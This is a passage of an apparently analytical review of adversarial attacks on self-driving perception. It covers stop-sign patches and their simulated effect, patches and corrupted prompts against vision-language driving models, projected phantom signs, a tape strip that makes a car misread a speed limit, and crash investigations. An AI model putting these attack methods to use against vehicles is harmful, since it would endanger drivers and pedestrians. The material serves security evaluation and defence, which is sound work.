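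The component-level success rate is the share of frames in which the detector missed the attacked sign, averaged over the nine ranges. The same calculation for the normal sign gives the middle column:

| Attack and detector | Normal sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.1% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
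| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% |

None of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed. This surprised Wang and colleagues, but it is less surprising given how often the detector, YOLO v2, missed normal signs. The attack with the highest success rate, 71.2%, raised the miss rate by less than 5 percentage points because YOLO v2 could not detect even a normal sign from more than 20 m away. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the normal one.

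The SIB attack on YOLO v3 did more damage, but mostly too far away. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector found the normal sign in every frame and the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. At 20 frames per second, the car receives about seven frames over this distance. With Apollo's tracking rule and independent misses, the chances are:

four detections in a row somewhere in seven frames = 0.904⁴ × (1 + 3 × 0.096) ≈ 86%

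six misses in a row in six given frames = 0.096⁶ ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

The tracker will therefore usually find the sign before the car reaches the 15 m point and almost never lose it afterwards. The detector also found the sign in 38% of frames between 20 and 25 m, so the track may start earlier, which makes the 86% a minimum.

Ten runs are too few to show that an attack never works. Even if the true violation rate were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no violations in ten runs.

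### SysAdv: choosing the attack for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which adapts existing attacks to the whole driving system by changing the sign sizes for which the search optimises the pattern.

A sign's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. As a car approaches at constant speed, the sign grows slowly at first and then quickly, so it is small in most frames. The number of frames in which it is about s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so it is 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is 60 pixels wide. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally, so many of their samples were of sizes that appear in few frames. SysAdv samples sizes in proportion to 1/s².

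It also limits the search to the distances that matter, from the braking distance to the distance at which the detector first finds a normal sign.

These are the violation rates with SysAdv, along with the share of frames in the critical range in which the detector missed the sign:

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph | Missed in critical range, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
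| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – | 33% → 85% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – | 34% → 66% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% | 27% → 57% |

The original attacks had a violation rate of 0% in all six cases, so the reported increase of about 70% is in percentage points. (The 10% result required an extra term that smooths the pattern.) Neither change alone produced the full increase, since realistic sizes raised the violation rate by an average of 20 points and the limited range raised it by 28.

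Ranking these attacks by their overall component score would have put them in the wrong order. With SysAdv, YOLO v5 missed the FTE sign in 62.3% of frames, and the car ran the sign in every run at 35 mph. The original RP2 attack had a higher score, 71.2%, but caused no violations. Speed also matters, because at 25 mph a car can wait until it is 10 m away before it brakes, and by then YOLO v5 usually finds the FTE sign.

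The dashes mark three cases that Wang and colleagues left out because the car sometimes ran the sign without any attack. This conflicts with their first set of results, which lists no violations for unattacked cars at any speed. The finding of no violations is secure only for the six remaining cases.

That finding also depends on hard braking. When Wang and colleagues repeated the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings, it again caused no violations with hard braking, but it caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs with gentle braking. A car that brakes gently has to start 36 m from the line, where the attack works much better. But YOLO v5 detected even the normal sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, so the car might have run the sign without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't report results without the attack for these settings.

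Pedestrians are another exception to the paper's conclusion that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system. An earlier attack printed on a T-shirt, without SysAdv, led to collisions with the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The conclusion therefore applies only to stop signs and a car that brakes hard.

### Do misses come in runs?

The simulation deletes each detection at random, independently of the others. Real misses are probably not independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At 30 mph, a sign 17 m away looks only about 4% larger in the next frame, so a detector that has just missed it will probably miss it again.

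The effect on the results could go either way. Suppose the detector misses the sign in half of 14 frames. The table compares independent misses with seven misses in one block:

| Event | Independent misses | Misses in one block |
|---|---|---|
| Six misses in a row (an existing track ends) | 8% | 100% |
| Four detections in a row (a new track starts) | 35% | 100% |

Scattered misses rarely end an existing track, so the simulation underestimates the attack once the car is tracking the sign. Before then, it overestimates the attack, because the misses keep interrupting the run of detections needed to start a track.

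Some evidence suggests that errors cluster in time. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, recorded a driving model's advice every half second as a simulated car approached a printed patch. They took 8 to 12 samples per approach, and about 75% contained the unsafe advice that the attacker wanted. If ten samples were independent, the longest streak of unsafe advice would average about five samples. The actual average was between 6.2 and 7.8, depending on the model and scene. Some of this clustering arises because the patches work best at medium distances. The simulation of Wang and colleagues already allows for differences in distance, so it would capture that part of the clustering but not the rest.

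### Pedestrians dressed as a stop sign

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested whether a perception error must persist to affect driving. Using YOLOv5 as a substitute model, they hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and printed it on pedestrians' T-shirts in CARLA. SimLingo then drove towards a junction where they had removed the real stop sign.

One T-shirt is much smaller than a road sign, so in some runs two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and stood so that the halves lined up in the car's camera. In others, they also walked along the pavement at roughly the car's speed, which kept the picture in view for longer. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with the car stopping for a sign that was not there:

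| T-shirt | One pedestrian | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Camellia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Camellia with hidden pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The number of detection errors did not predict these stops. SimLingo reported a stop sign 25.8 times per run when the pair with the hidden pattern stood still and 22.3 times when they walked, but the car stopped only in the walking runs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that a steady series of false reports slowed the car before the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

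With so few runs, the results support an effect of movement more strongly than an effect of the hidden pattern. By Fisher's exact test, a difference as large as five stops against none would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as five against three about 65% of the time. The optimised pattern may therefore have added nothing to an ordinary picture of a red flower.

### End-to-end models with attacked cameras

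End-to-end models often have no separate tracker that could discard a brief error. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests two such models, TransFuser and InterFuser, in CARLA and also proposes an attack detector. Both models combine cameras with LiDAR and output a path. InterFuser also has a safety controller that restricts its steering, throttle and brake commands.

Sahu and colleagues altered only the camera images. They blurred them as if sound waves had disturbed the image stabiliser, added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, or added faint pixel patterns designed to make detectors report ghost objects. They did this in every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames per second. CARLA scores the drive as follows:

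driving score = percentage of the route completed × the penalties for all violations, multiplied together

Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and each red light the car runs multiplies it by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits three vehicles scores 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6. These are the scores for the strongest version of each attack:

| Attack | Frames attacked | TransFuser | InterFuser |
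|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | every | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects (ε = 8) | every | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Ghost objects (ε = 8) | every 4th | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| Ghost objects (ε = 8) | every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Coloured strips | every | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Coloured strips | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Coloured strips | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

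The paper reports score losses of up to 99%. TransFuser scored close to zero with both constant blur and constant coloured strips, but its behaviour was very different. With blur, the car had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. With the strips, it got stuck after about 3 m of a 1,130 m route without hitting anything, which is a much less dangerous failure.

Losses this large are also unusual. Across the 18 attack settings for each model, the median score was 21.6 for TransFuser and 60 for InterFuser. Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack. In three attacked runs, it completed the route without a violation and so scored higher than it did when not attacked.

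The results for coloured strips follow no clear pattern. TransFuser drove perfectly with strong strips in every fourth frame but had three collisions with strips in only every eleventh frame. Sahu and colleagues used a single route and apparently ran each setting once, although they acknowledge that the simulator is partly random. One collision removes 40% of the score, so small differences between settings mean little. The trend for blur is more convincing because both models' scores fell steadily as the blur became more frequent.

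Blurring fewer than two frames per second was enough to make TransFuser collide twice. A tracker like Apollo's would not drop an object after a single missed frame. If repeated runs confirm this result, it would mean that an end-to-end model can be sensitive to errors that a modular system would filter out. The clean LiDAR data did not prevent the collisions, which fits the earlier finding that a second sensor gives only partial protection.

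With blur in every fourth frame, the car driven by TransFuser had three collisions, even though it stayed closer to the lane centre on average (0.13 m away) than it did without an attack (0.23 m). A test that measured only lane keeping would have shown an improvement.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports that nearly invisible image changes seriously degrade end-to-end models in CARLA. The attacker needs gradients from the model's transformer but no access to its planning stage.

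### Driving models that answer in words

Vision-language driving models describe the scene in words and recommend an action. In their *Comparative Analysis*, Fernandez and colleagues tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD with adversarial patches in the CARLA simulator. One patch, on a bus shelter near a crosswalk, was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. The other, on a motorway billboard, was meant to make the model recommend turning right into a concrete barrier.

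The attack was black-box, and each patch took about 6,000 queries to optimise. The search compared the meaning of the model's answer with that of a target sentence and kept the changes that brought them closer. It therefore worked the same way for all three models, although their answers have different formats.

| Model | Unsafe advice without attack | Unsafe advice with patch | Pedestrian mentioned: clean → patch | Barrier mentioned: clean → patch |
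|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92% → 21% | 89% → 48% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 90% → 35% | 91% → 58% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 95% → 48% | 87% → 52% |

The three systems have almost identical average rates of unsafe advice, but their rates differ at the distances where the car has to decide. Between 10 and 25 m from the crosswalk, OmniDrive gave unsafe advice in 82% to 91% of frames, more than either of the others, although its overall average is the lowest. LeapVAD did best at these distances.

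The models sometimes gave unsafe advice even when they had detected the danger. On the motorway, OmniDrive's answers mentioned the barrier in 58% of frames and advised turning right in 76%, so they did both in at least 34%. A test of barrier detection alone would have missed these errors. The true overlap may be smaller, because Fernandez and colleagues searched the answers for keywords, which would also count a statement that there was no barrier.

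The experiment is described as closed-loop, but its scores count unsafe advice, not crashes. There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. Dolphins shrinks its input to 336 × 336 pixels, so a patch that covers 5% to 7% of the image's width is only about 17 to 24 pixels wide when the car is 10 m from the crosswalk. During the search, brightness varied by no more than 10%, far less than the difference between sun and shade. The experiment apparently did not use an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern as a control. In the AdvRoad study, such controls showed that a plain photograph of a car could account for much of the effect.

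Different manufacturers may use different models, so it matters whether one patch can fool several. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tried each model's patch on the other two. The patches kept 73% to 91% of their original success and produced unsafe advice in 65% to 79% of frames. The paper ranks Dolphins as the most vulnerable to other models' patches, but Dolphins' score of 0.82 is barely higher than OmniDrive's 0.81.

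A successful attack, as reported, does not always mean worse driving. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered driving videos and reported success rates of 46% to 47% against the vision language model Dolphins and 84% to 97% against the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL. They measured success by how few words the new answer shared with the original. As they note, "slow down" and "reduce speed" mean the same thing but share no words.

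### The text channel

Some driving models also take text as input, which image and LiDAR benchmarks leave out. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested this input on NVIDIA's Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, which write out their reasoning and output a path. The tests altered only the written prompt, by changing capitalization, scrambling words and adding typos.

In a closed-loop simulation of 50 real driving clips, the text was corrupted at random at each step. Alpamayo1 drifted further from the recorded path than it did with clean text in 72% of clips, and Alpamayo1.5 did so in 48%. Few of these deviations ended in a crash, and Alpamayo1 had about three or four additional collisions. Clearly written malicious instructions had almost no effect on the path, so the models were more sensitive to the form of the text than to its meaning.

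The written reasoning often changed while the path stayed the same, and sometimes hardly changed when the path changed a lot. A tester who reads only the reasoning could therefore miss a dangerous path.

Closed-loop driving may have amplified the errors. On single recorded scenes, a search over up to 100 corrupted prompts shifted Alpamayo1's path by the required amount in only 34% of cases. In closed loop, corrupted prompts succeeded in 72% of clips without any search. However, the two tests have different criteria for success, and part of the 72% may be due to chance, because two simulations can differ even when both use clean text. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the drift of a clean run but don't report how often a second clean run would have counted as a success.

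### When component scores mislead

A component score overstates the danger of a hiding attack when most misses are too far away to matter or too brief to end a track. It understates the danger when the average is moderate but misses are almost continuous just before the braking point. It can also understate the danger when a model detects the hazard and still chooses the wrong action, as OmniDrive did.

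For modular systems, a better use of the same detection data is to estimate how likely the car is to reach its braking distance without having tracked the object. With Apollo's rule of four detections in a row, this simple calculation comes close to the simulated results for SysAdv's version of FTE:

| Detector and speed | Calculated violations | Simulated violations |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3, 25 mph | 57% | 40% |
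| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 30 mph | 81% | 80% |

Both columns assume independent misses, so their agreement doesn't validate that assumption. But it does show that detection rates by distance contain most of the information that the overall average discards. End-to-end models may have no object list to score this way, so they have to be tested by how they drive.

How far to trust these simulations depends on where their perception errors come from. Wang and colleagues measured errors with printed signs and a real camera and simulated only the consequences, so their detection rates are the most realistic of these studies. In the CARLA studies, the simulator rendered the whole scene, so printing and a real lens could not alter a patch's colours. AdvRoad's printed posters worked much less often in shade than in sunlight, so success rates for simulated patches are probably too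 high. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA can't reproduce the full complexity of real roads and call for tests with physical displays on a closed course.

Simulation is more reliable for comparing conditions than for predicting failure rates. Suppose a pair of walking pedestrians stops the car and a stationary pair doesn't. The simulator's errors are largely the same in both cases, so they are unlikely to explain the difference, and enough repeated runs can rule out chance. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which results from the SVL simulator closely matched physical tests, but they say it is unclear whether their own attacks would work on real driving systems.

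## Tests on production vehicles

Most testers of production cars have no access to the perception software, so they put an altered sign or marking by the road, drive past it and watch the dashboard or the car's movements. This tests the whole system, including any tracking or filtering after the detector. But when an attack fails, the tester can only guess which part stopped it.

### Single-car demonstrations from 2019 and 2020

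Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The team had broken into the car's computer, so it could feed in its own images and read the network's output. Each attempt took at least a second, which was too slow for black-box methods that need very many attempts.

Keen Lab could make the car lose a real lane line only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Creating a false lane was much easier. A few small stickers on the ground at an intersection led the car, in Autosteer mode, into the oncoming lane. Keen Lab suspected that real lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered ones. That training could also explain the false lane, since a network that learns to complete a lane from fragments may do the same with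 stickers. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time. It also cited security updates from 2017 and 2018, but these fixed the remote break-in, not the lane recognition.

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, reports tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which read speed signs with a Mobileye camera system. The researchers started with four optimised stickers on a 35 mph sign and kept removing them until they found that one 5 cm strip of black tape, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car read 85 mph. With an early version of Tesla's cruise control, the car began to speed up, and the tester braked well before it reached 85.

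Mobileye responded that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla planned to fix the existing cars. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016 (Fortune, 2020). A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not make the same mistake in what McAfee called very limited testing.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used ordinary pictures with no optimisation. They projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, and a Model X on cruise control slowed from 18 to 14 mph. When a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen, a Model X with newer hardware stopped in the middle of the road. In a separate test with a screen 2 m away, the car recognised every phantom sign shown for longer than 0.42 seconds.

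The Model X also had radar, which could not have detected a projected pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla let the camera trigger braking on its own as a precaution. They don't expect a simple patch to solve the problem, because nobody had trained the detector to distinguish pictures from real objects.

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise, argued that the attack would not have worked on most cars with LiDAR, which measures distance and does not detect projected images. His comments appear in *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University. The researchers had not tested cars with LiDAR. LiDAR can show that the road is empty where a projected pedestrian seems to stand, but the software has to use that evidence. In ATLAS, the fused detector LoGoNet did not check whether its sensors agreed.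 A stop sign on a billboard is harder to rule out, because LiDAR measures a solid, flat surface there.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

These demonstrations don't show how common such weaknesses are across the market. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at NDSS in 2025. They estimate that their set-up represents at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To protect the makers, they listed five models, one of which they had not tested.

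Wang, Xie and colleagues used the hiding attacks RP2, SIB and FTE, which also appeared in the simulated stop-sign tests. Earlier work had shown only these three to hide physical signs from detectors other than the ones used to design them. The researchers prepared each attack with two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and applied the attacks to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. This gave six versions of each type of sign, so the 30 combinations they tested amount to five pairings of a car with a type of sign.

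The tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, always in similar light. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign and succeeded if it did not, and the researchers repeated each test several times. Twenty-eight combinations had no effect, and the other two worked every time:

overall success = (2 × 100% + 28 × 0%) / 30 = 6.67%

The average in the original papers was 51.6%. One of those papers, on FTE, reported success against a commercial car, but the new tests show that this result does not hold for cars in general.

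The 6.67% average comes from two combinations in which the attack worked every time and 28 in which it never worked. The functions in those two combinations are much more vulnerable than the research models. The share of vulnerable functions on the market is very uncertain. If the 30 combinations were independent, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. They are not independent, because the same car and sign appear in six of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

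The 51.6% and 6.67% figures also measure different things. Earlier studies mostly counted the frames or images in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang, Xie and colleagues counted the tests in which the car never displayed it.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a feature in many commercial systems that makes this difference especially large. They demonstrated it as follows:

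1. Show the car a stop sign for one second.
2. Hide the sign.
3. Wait 60 seconds and look at the dashboard.

The car still displayed the stop sign. It had stored the sign's type and position, which such systems keep until the car no longer has to react to the sign, for example because it has passed it. The researchers call this *spatial memorization*. By comparison, Apollo's tracker would drop the sign after 0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second.

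Because the car remembers signs it has detected, an attack that fools detection half the time can affect the car always or never. Suppose a hiding attack fails throughout the first half of the approach and works throughout the second. Its average success rate is 50%, but it has no effect because the car has already stored the sign. An appearing attack with the same pattern also averages 50%, but it succeeds because the car stores the false sign in the second half.

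Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate on production cars, but it can't be the whole explanation. One of the four cars doesn't have the memory but resisted every attack, apparently because the attacks failed to transfer to its detector. Another car was fooled despite having the memory.

### Every moment or just one

The effect of the memory follows from basic probability. Suppose the car could detect the sign over the last d metres, drives at speed v and needs to see a sign for at least t seconds to store it. The approach then contains this many separate chances to store the sign:

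n = d / (v × t)

For example, a car that drives the last 20 m at 10 m/s and needs 0.1 seconds has 20 chances, or detection moments.

Let h₁ be the probability that a hiding attack works at the first moment, h₂ at the second, and so on. A single failure puts the sign into memory, so the attack has to work at all n moments. If the moments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

hiding success = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

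An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every moment. If it works with probability a₁ at the first moment, it fails there with probability 1 − a₁. Multiplying these failure probabilities gives the chance that the false sign never enters the memory, and the attack succeeds in all other cases:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

With 20 independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment and an appearing attack that works only 10% of the time give these results:

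hiding success = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

appearing success = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A component-level test would rank the hiding attack far above the appearing attack, but the order would be reversed on the road. To succeed on half of all approaches, the hiding attack would need a 96.6% chance of working at each moment, while the appearing attack would need only 3.4%. At 5 m/s, the same stretch contains 40 moments, so the hiding attack's success rate falls to 1.5%.

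Averages are even less informative when the success rate varies along the approach. A hiding attack that always works at 19 of 20 moments, but works only 20% of the time at the other, has an average success rate of 96%. Yet it succeeds on only 20% of approaches, because the outcome depends entirely on that one moment.

The formulas also help explain why the tests on cars with this memory produced only complete successes and complete failures. With 20 independent moments, a hiding attack succeeds on between 5% and 95% of approaches only if its success rate per moment is between 86.1% and 99.7%. At almost any lower rate, the attack appears to fail completely.

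When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied their new measure to earlier white-box attacks, average success fell from about 56% to about 7%. Hiding attacks transferred from a substitute model averaged about 13%. Transferred attacks rely on less information about the target model and should not do better, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of attacks. One design improvement that had seemed to raise success by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about 1 under the new measure.

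These formulas assume independence, but real misses probably cluster in time. The following table keeps the rates of 90% and 10% per moment and changes only how strongly the 20 moments are linked:

| How the moments are linked | Hiding success | Appearing success |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four independent groups of five identical results | 66% | 34% |
| All 20 results identical | 90% | 10% |

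When detection results cluster, hiding attacks are more dangerous than they would be if the results were independent, and appearing attacks are less dangerous. In the extreme case, where all results within an approach are the same, the car's memory makes no difference and the component-level rates are correct. A tester can avoid assuming independence by recording complete approaches and counting how many contain no detection long enough for the car to store the sign.

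The asymmetry holds even if success at one moment is not independent of success at another. If both attacks have the same chance of working at each moment, the hiding attack can never do better over the whole approach, because it has to work every time and the other attack only has to work once. Keen Lab's experience with lane lines is consistent with this, although spatial memory of signs played no part in it.

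### False signs on newer cars

The appearing attack DiffSign worked much better on production cars. Ma and colleagues drove two cars from leading brands past their printed posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. The main test used a false 5 km/h speed limit because one car could not recognise stop signs. The team also tried a false "Children Crossing" sign on one car. A researcher in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass, the team moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory of signs was clear.

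The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes. A poster that often fails in single frames could still produce such a result. The false stop sign succeeded in 47.8% of frames at night, and at that rate the formula gives a 96% chance of at least one success in five independent moments. Ma and colleagues make a similar argument and expect the attack to succeed 100% of the time on a car with spatial memory, even at night.

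The contrast between 97% and 6.67% is not a clean test of the formula, because the two studies used different attacks and probably different cars. One of the attacks, DiffSign, also transfers unusually well. A fair test would compare hiding and appearing attacks on the same car, with similar success rates at any given moment.

The 97% also doesn't show how much the optimisation contributed. The false speed limit started from a picture of a real sign, so the cars might have accepted any poster with a similar shape and colours. Ma and colleagues report no test of an unoptimised poster on these cars. Such a test matters because, in McAfee's experiment, a plain strip of tape worked as well as the optimised stickers.

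A car that displays a sign on its dashboard does not always respond to it, and Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation. Their false stop sign, DiffSign, made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while older appearing attacks never did. They attribute the difference mainly to distance. An appearing attack needs to fool the detector only once, but early enough for the car to react. The detector recognised the older SIB poster only from about 15 m, too late to affect the car's decision, but recognised the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 m.

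### Limits of testing closed systems

A tester can learn very little from the dashboard. When a car displays the correct sign despite an attack, the detector may have resisted the pattern completely, or it may have recognised the sign for a fraction of a second and stored it. In the first case the car would probably resist a somewhat stronger attack, but in the second it might not. A failed black-box attack is therefore weak evidence about the worst case.

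Recorded data are not a reliable substitute for tests on the road. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a full-scale autonomous vehicle with 72 changes to its camera and LiDAR data. Results from recorded data did not consistently carry over to the vehicle.

The tests also cover a narrow range of cars and conditions. The NDSS study covered four models in bright sunshine, and Ma and colleagues tested two. These results can become outdated when the maker changes the camera or updates the software, as the McAfee tests showed with two generations of Mobileye cameras. An update could remove or introduce a weakness, and the tester would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

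Both recent studies withheld the makers' names for security reasons. This protects owners from copycat attacks but prevents other researchers from repeating the tests on the same models. Owners can't tell whether their car is a model that missed the sign every time, and nobody outside the companies and research teams can check whether a later update fixed the problem.

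## Incident records of vehicles on public roads

Evidence from ordinary traffic consists of crash investigations, owners' complaints and recalls. These records can show whether the errors that attacks cause (missed objects, phantom objects, labels that keep changing and wrong distances) also occur without an attacker. Most of the records come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They usually describe what the car did, but only sometimes what its software perceived.

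### Vehicles missed in glare, fog and dust

Of the failures found in stress tests, missed objects have the closest match in incident records. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only Level 2 system, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

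This fits the corruption benchmarks, where camera-only detectors lost the most accuracy. But NHTSA alleges a defect in a different part of FSD, the software that should recognise a degraded camera image and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either didn't recognise the conditions or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Detection benchmarks count missed objects but don't test whether the system detects that its view has deteriorated. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

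In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and this step is often the last before a recall. NHTSA was still collecting evidence in July. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks for everything connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of Tesla's camera-only design, which the company began adopting in 2021 in place of cameras and radar.

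### Braking with nothing ahead

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation into sudden braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, but no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is about 3.4 m/s², the rate that Wang and colleagues used for gentle braking in their simulations. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and incidents later fell to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

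An appearing attack could have the same effect, but NHTSA doesn't say what the software perceived, so the causes may differ. The software may have detected an object that wasn't there, placed a vehicle from the next lane in the car's path or misread a speed limit. Many owners mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some patterns in Tesla's data coincided with the move to cameras alone. Both observations are consistent with a camera error but don't identify it.

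NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it states that closing the case does not rule out a defect. The published summaries of these two Tesla investigations don't give the distances that the software estimated, so neither investigation establishes that the software misjudged a distance.

### A pedestrian with a changing label

One investigation does show what the software perceived. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the car's output:

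| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
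| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Keeping those positions might not have been enough, because even when a label persisted, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

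The delay left the car too little distance to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a stop from 44.6 mph takes about 42 m. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 48 m from the impact point 2.5 seconds before impact and about 28 m away 1.5 seconds before. Stopping in time therefore required a correct prediction more than two seconds before impact, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before.

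Even then, the system suppressed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. As in the simulated trackers, such a delay protects against phantom objects but slows the response to real ones. The operator, whose job was to intervene, looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

An ordinary scene caused the kind of misclassification that attacks on a detector's class output are designed to produce. Average precision counts each wrong label as an error but does not measure how often the label switches, and here the switching erased the tracking history. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. It told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

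### From emergency-scene crashes to a controlled test

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the 16 cases, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. So in many of these crashes, some part of the car's software detected the obstacle, but too late to prevent the collision.

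In *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues tested whether the flashing lights could have contributed. They fitted a white Honda Civic with blue and red emergency lights and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four widely used detectors on the video. With the lights off, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With them on, confidence rose and fell repeatedly, and for three of the detectors it dropped below 0.4 at times. For one of them, SSD, confidence was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on. Footage from six other driver-assistance cameras showed similar swings.

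Two further measurements suggest that the lights were the cause. A light sensor recorded a blue emergency light flashing about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence varied at the same rate. The effect also grew as daylight faded. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

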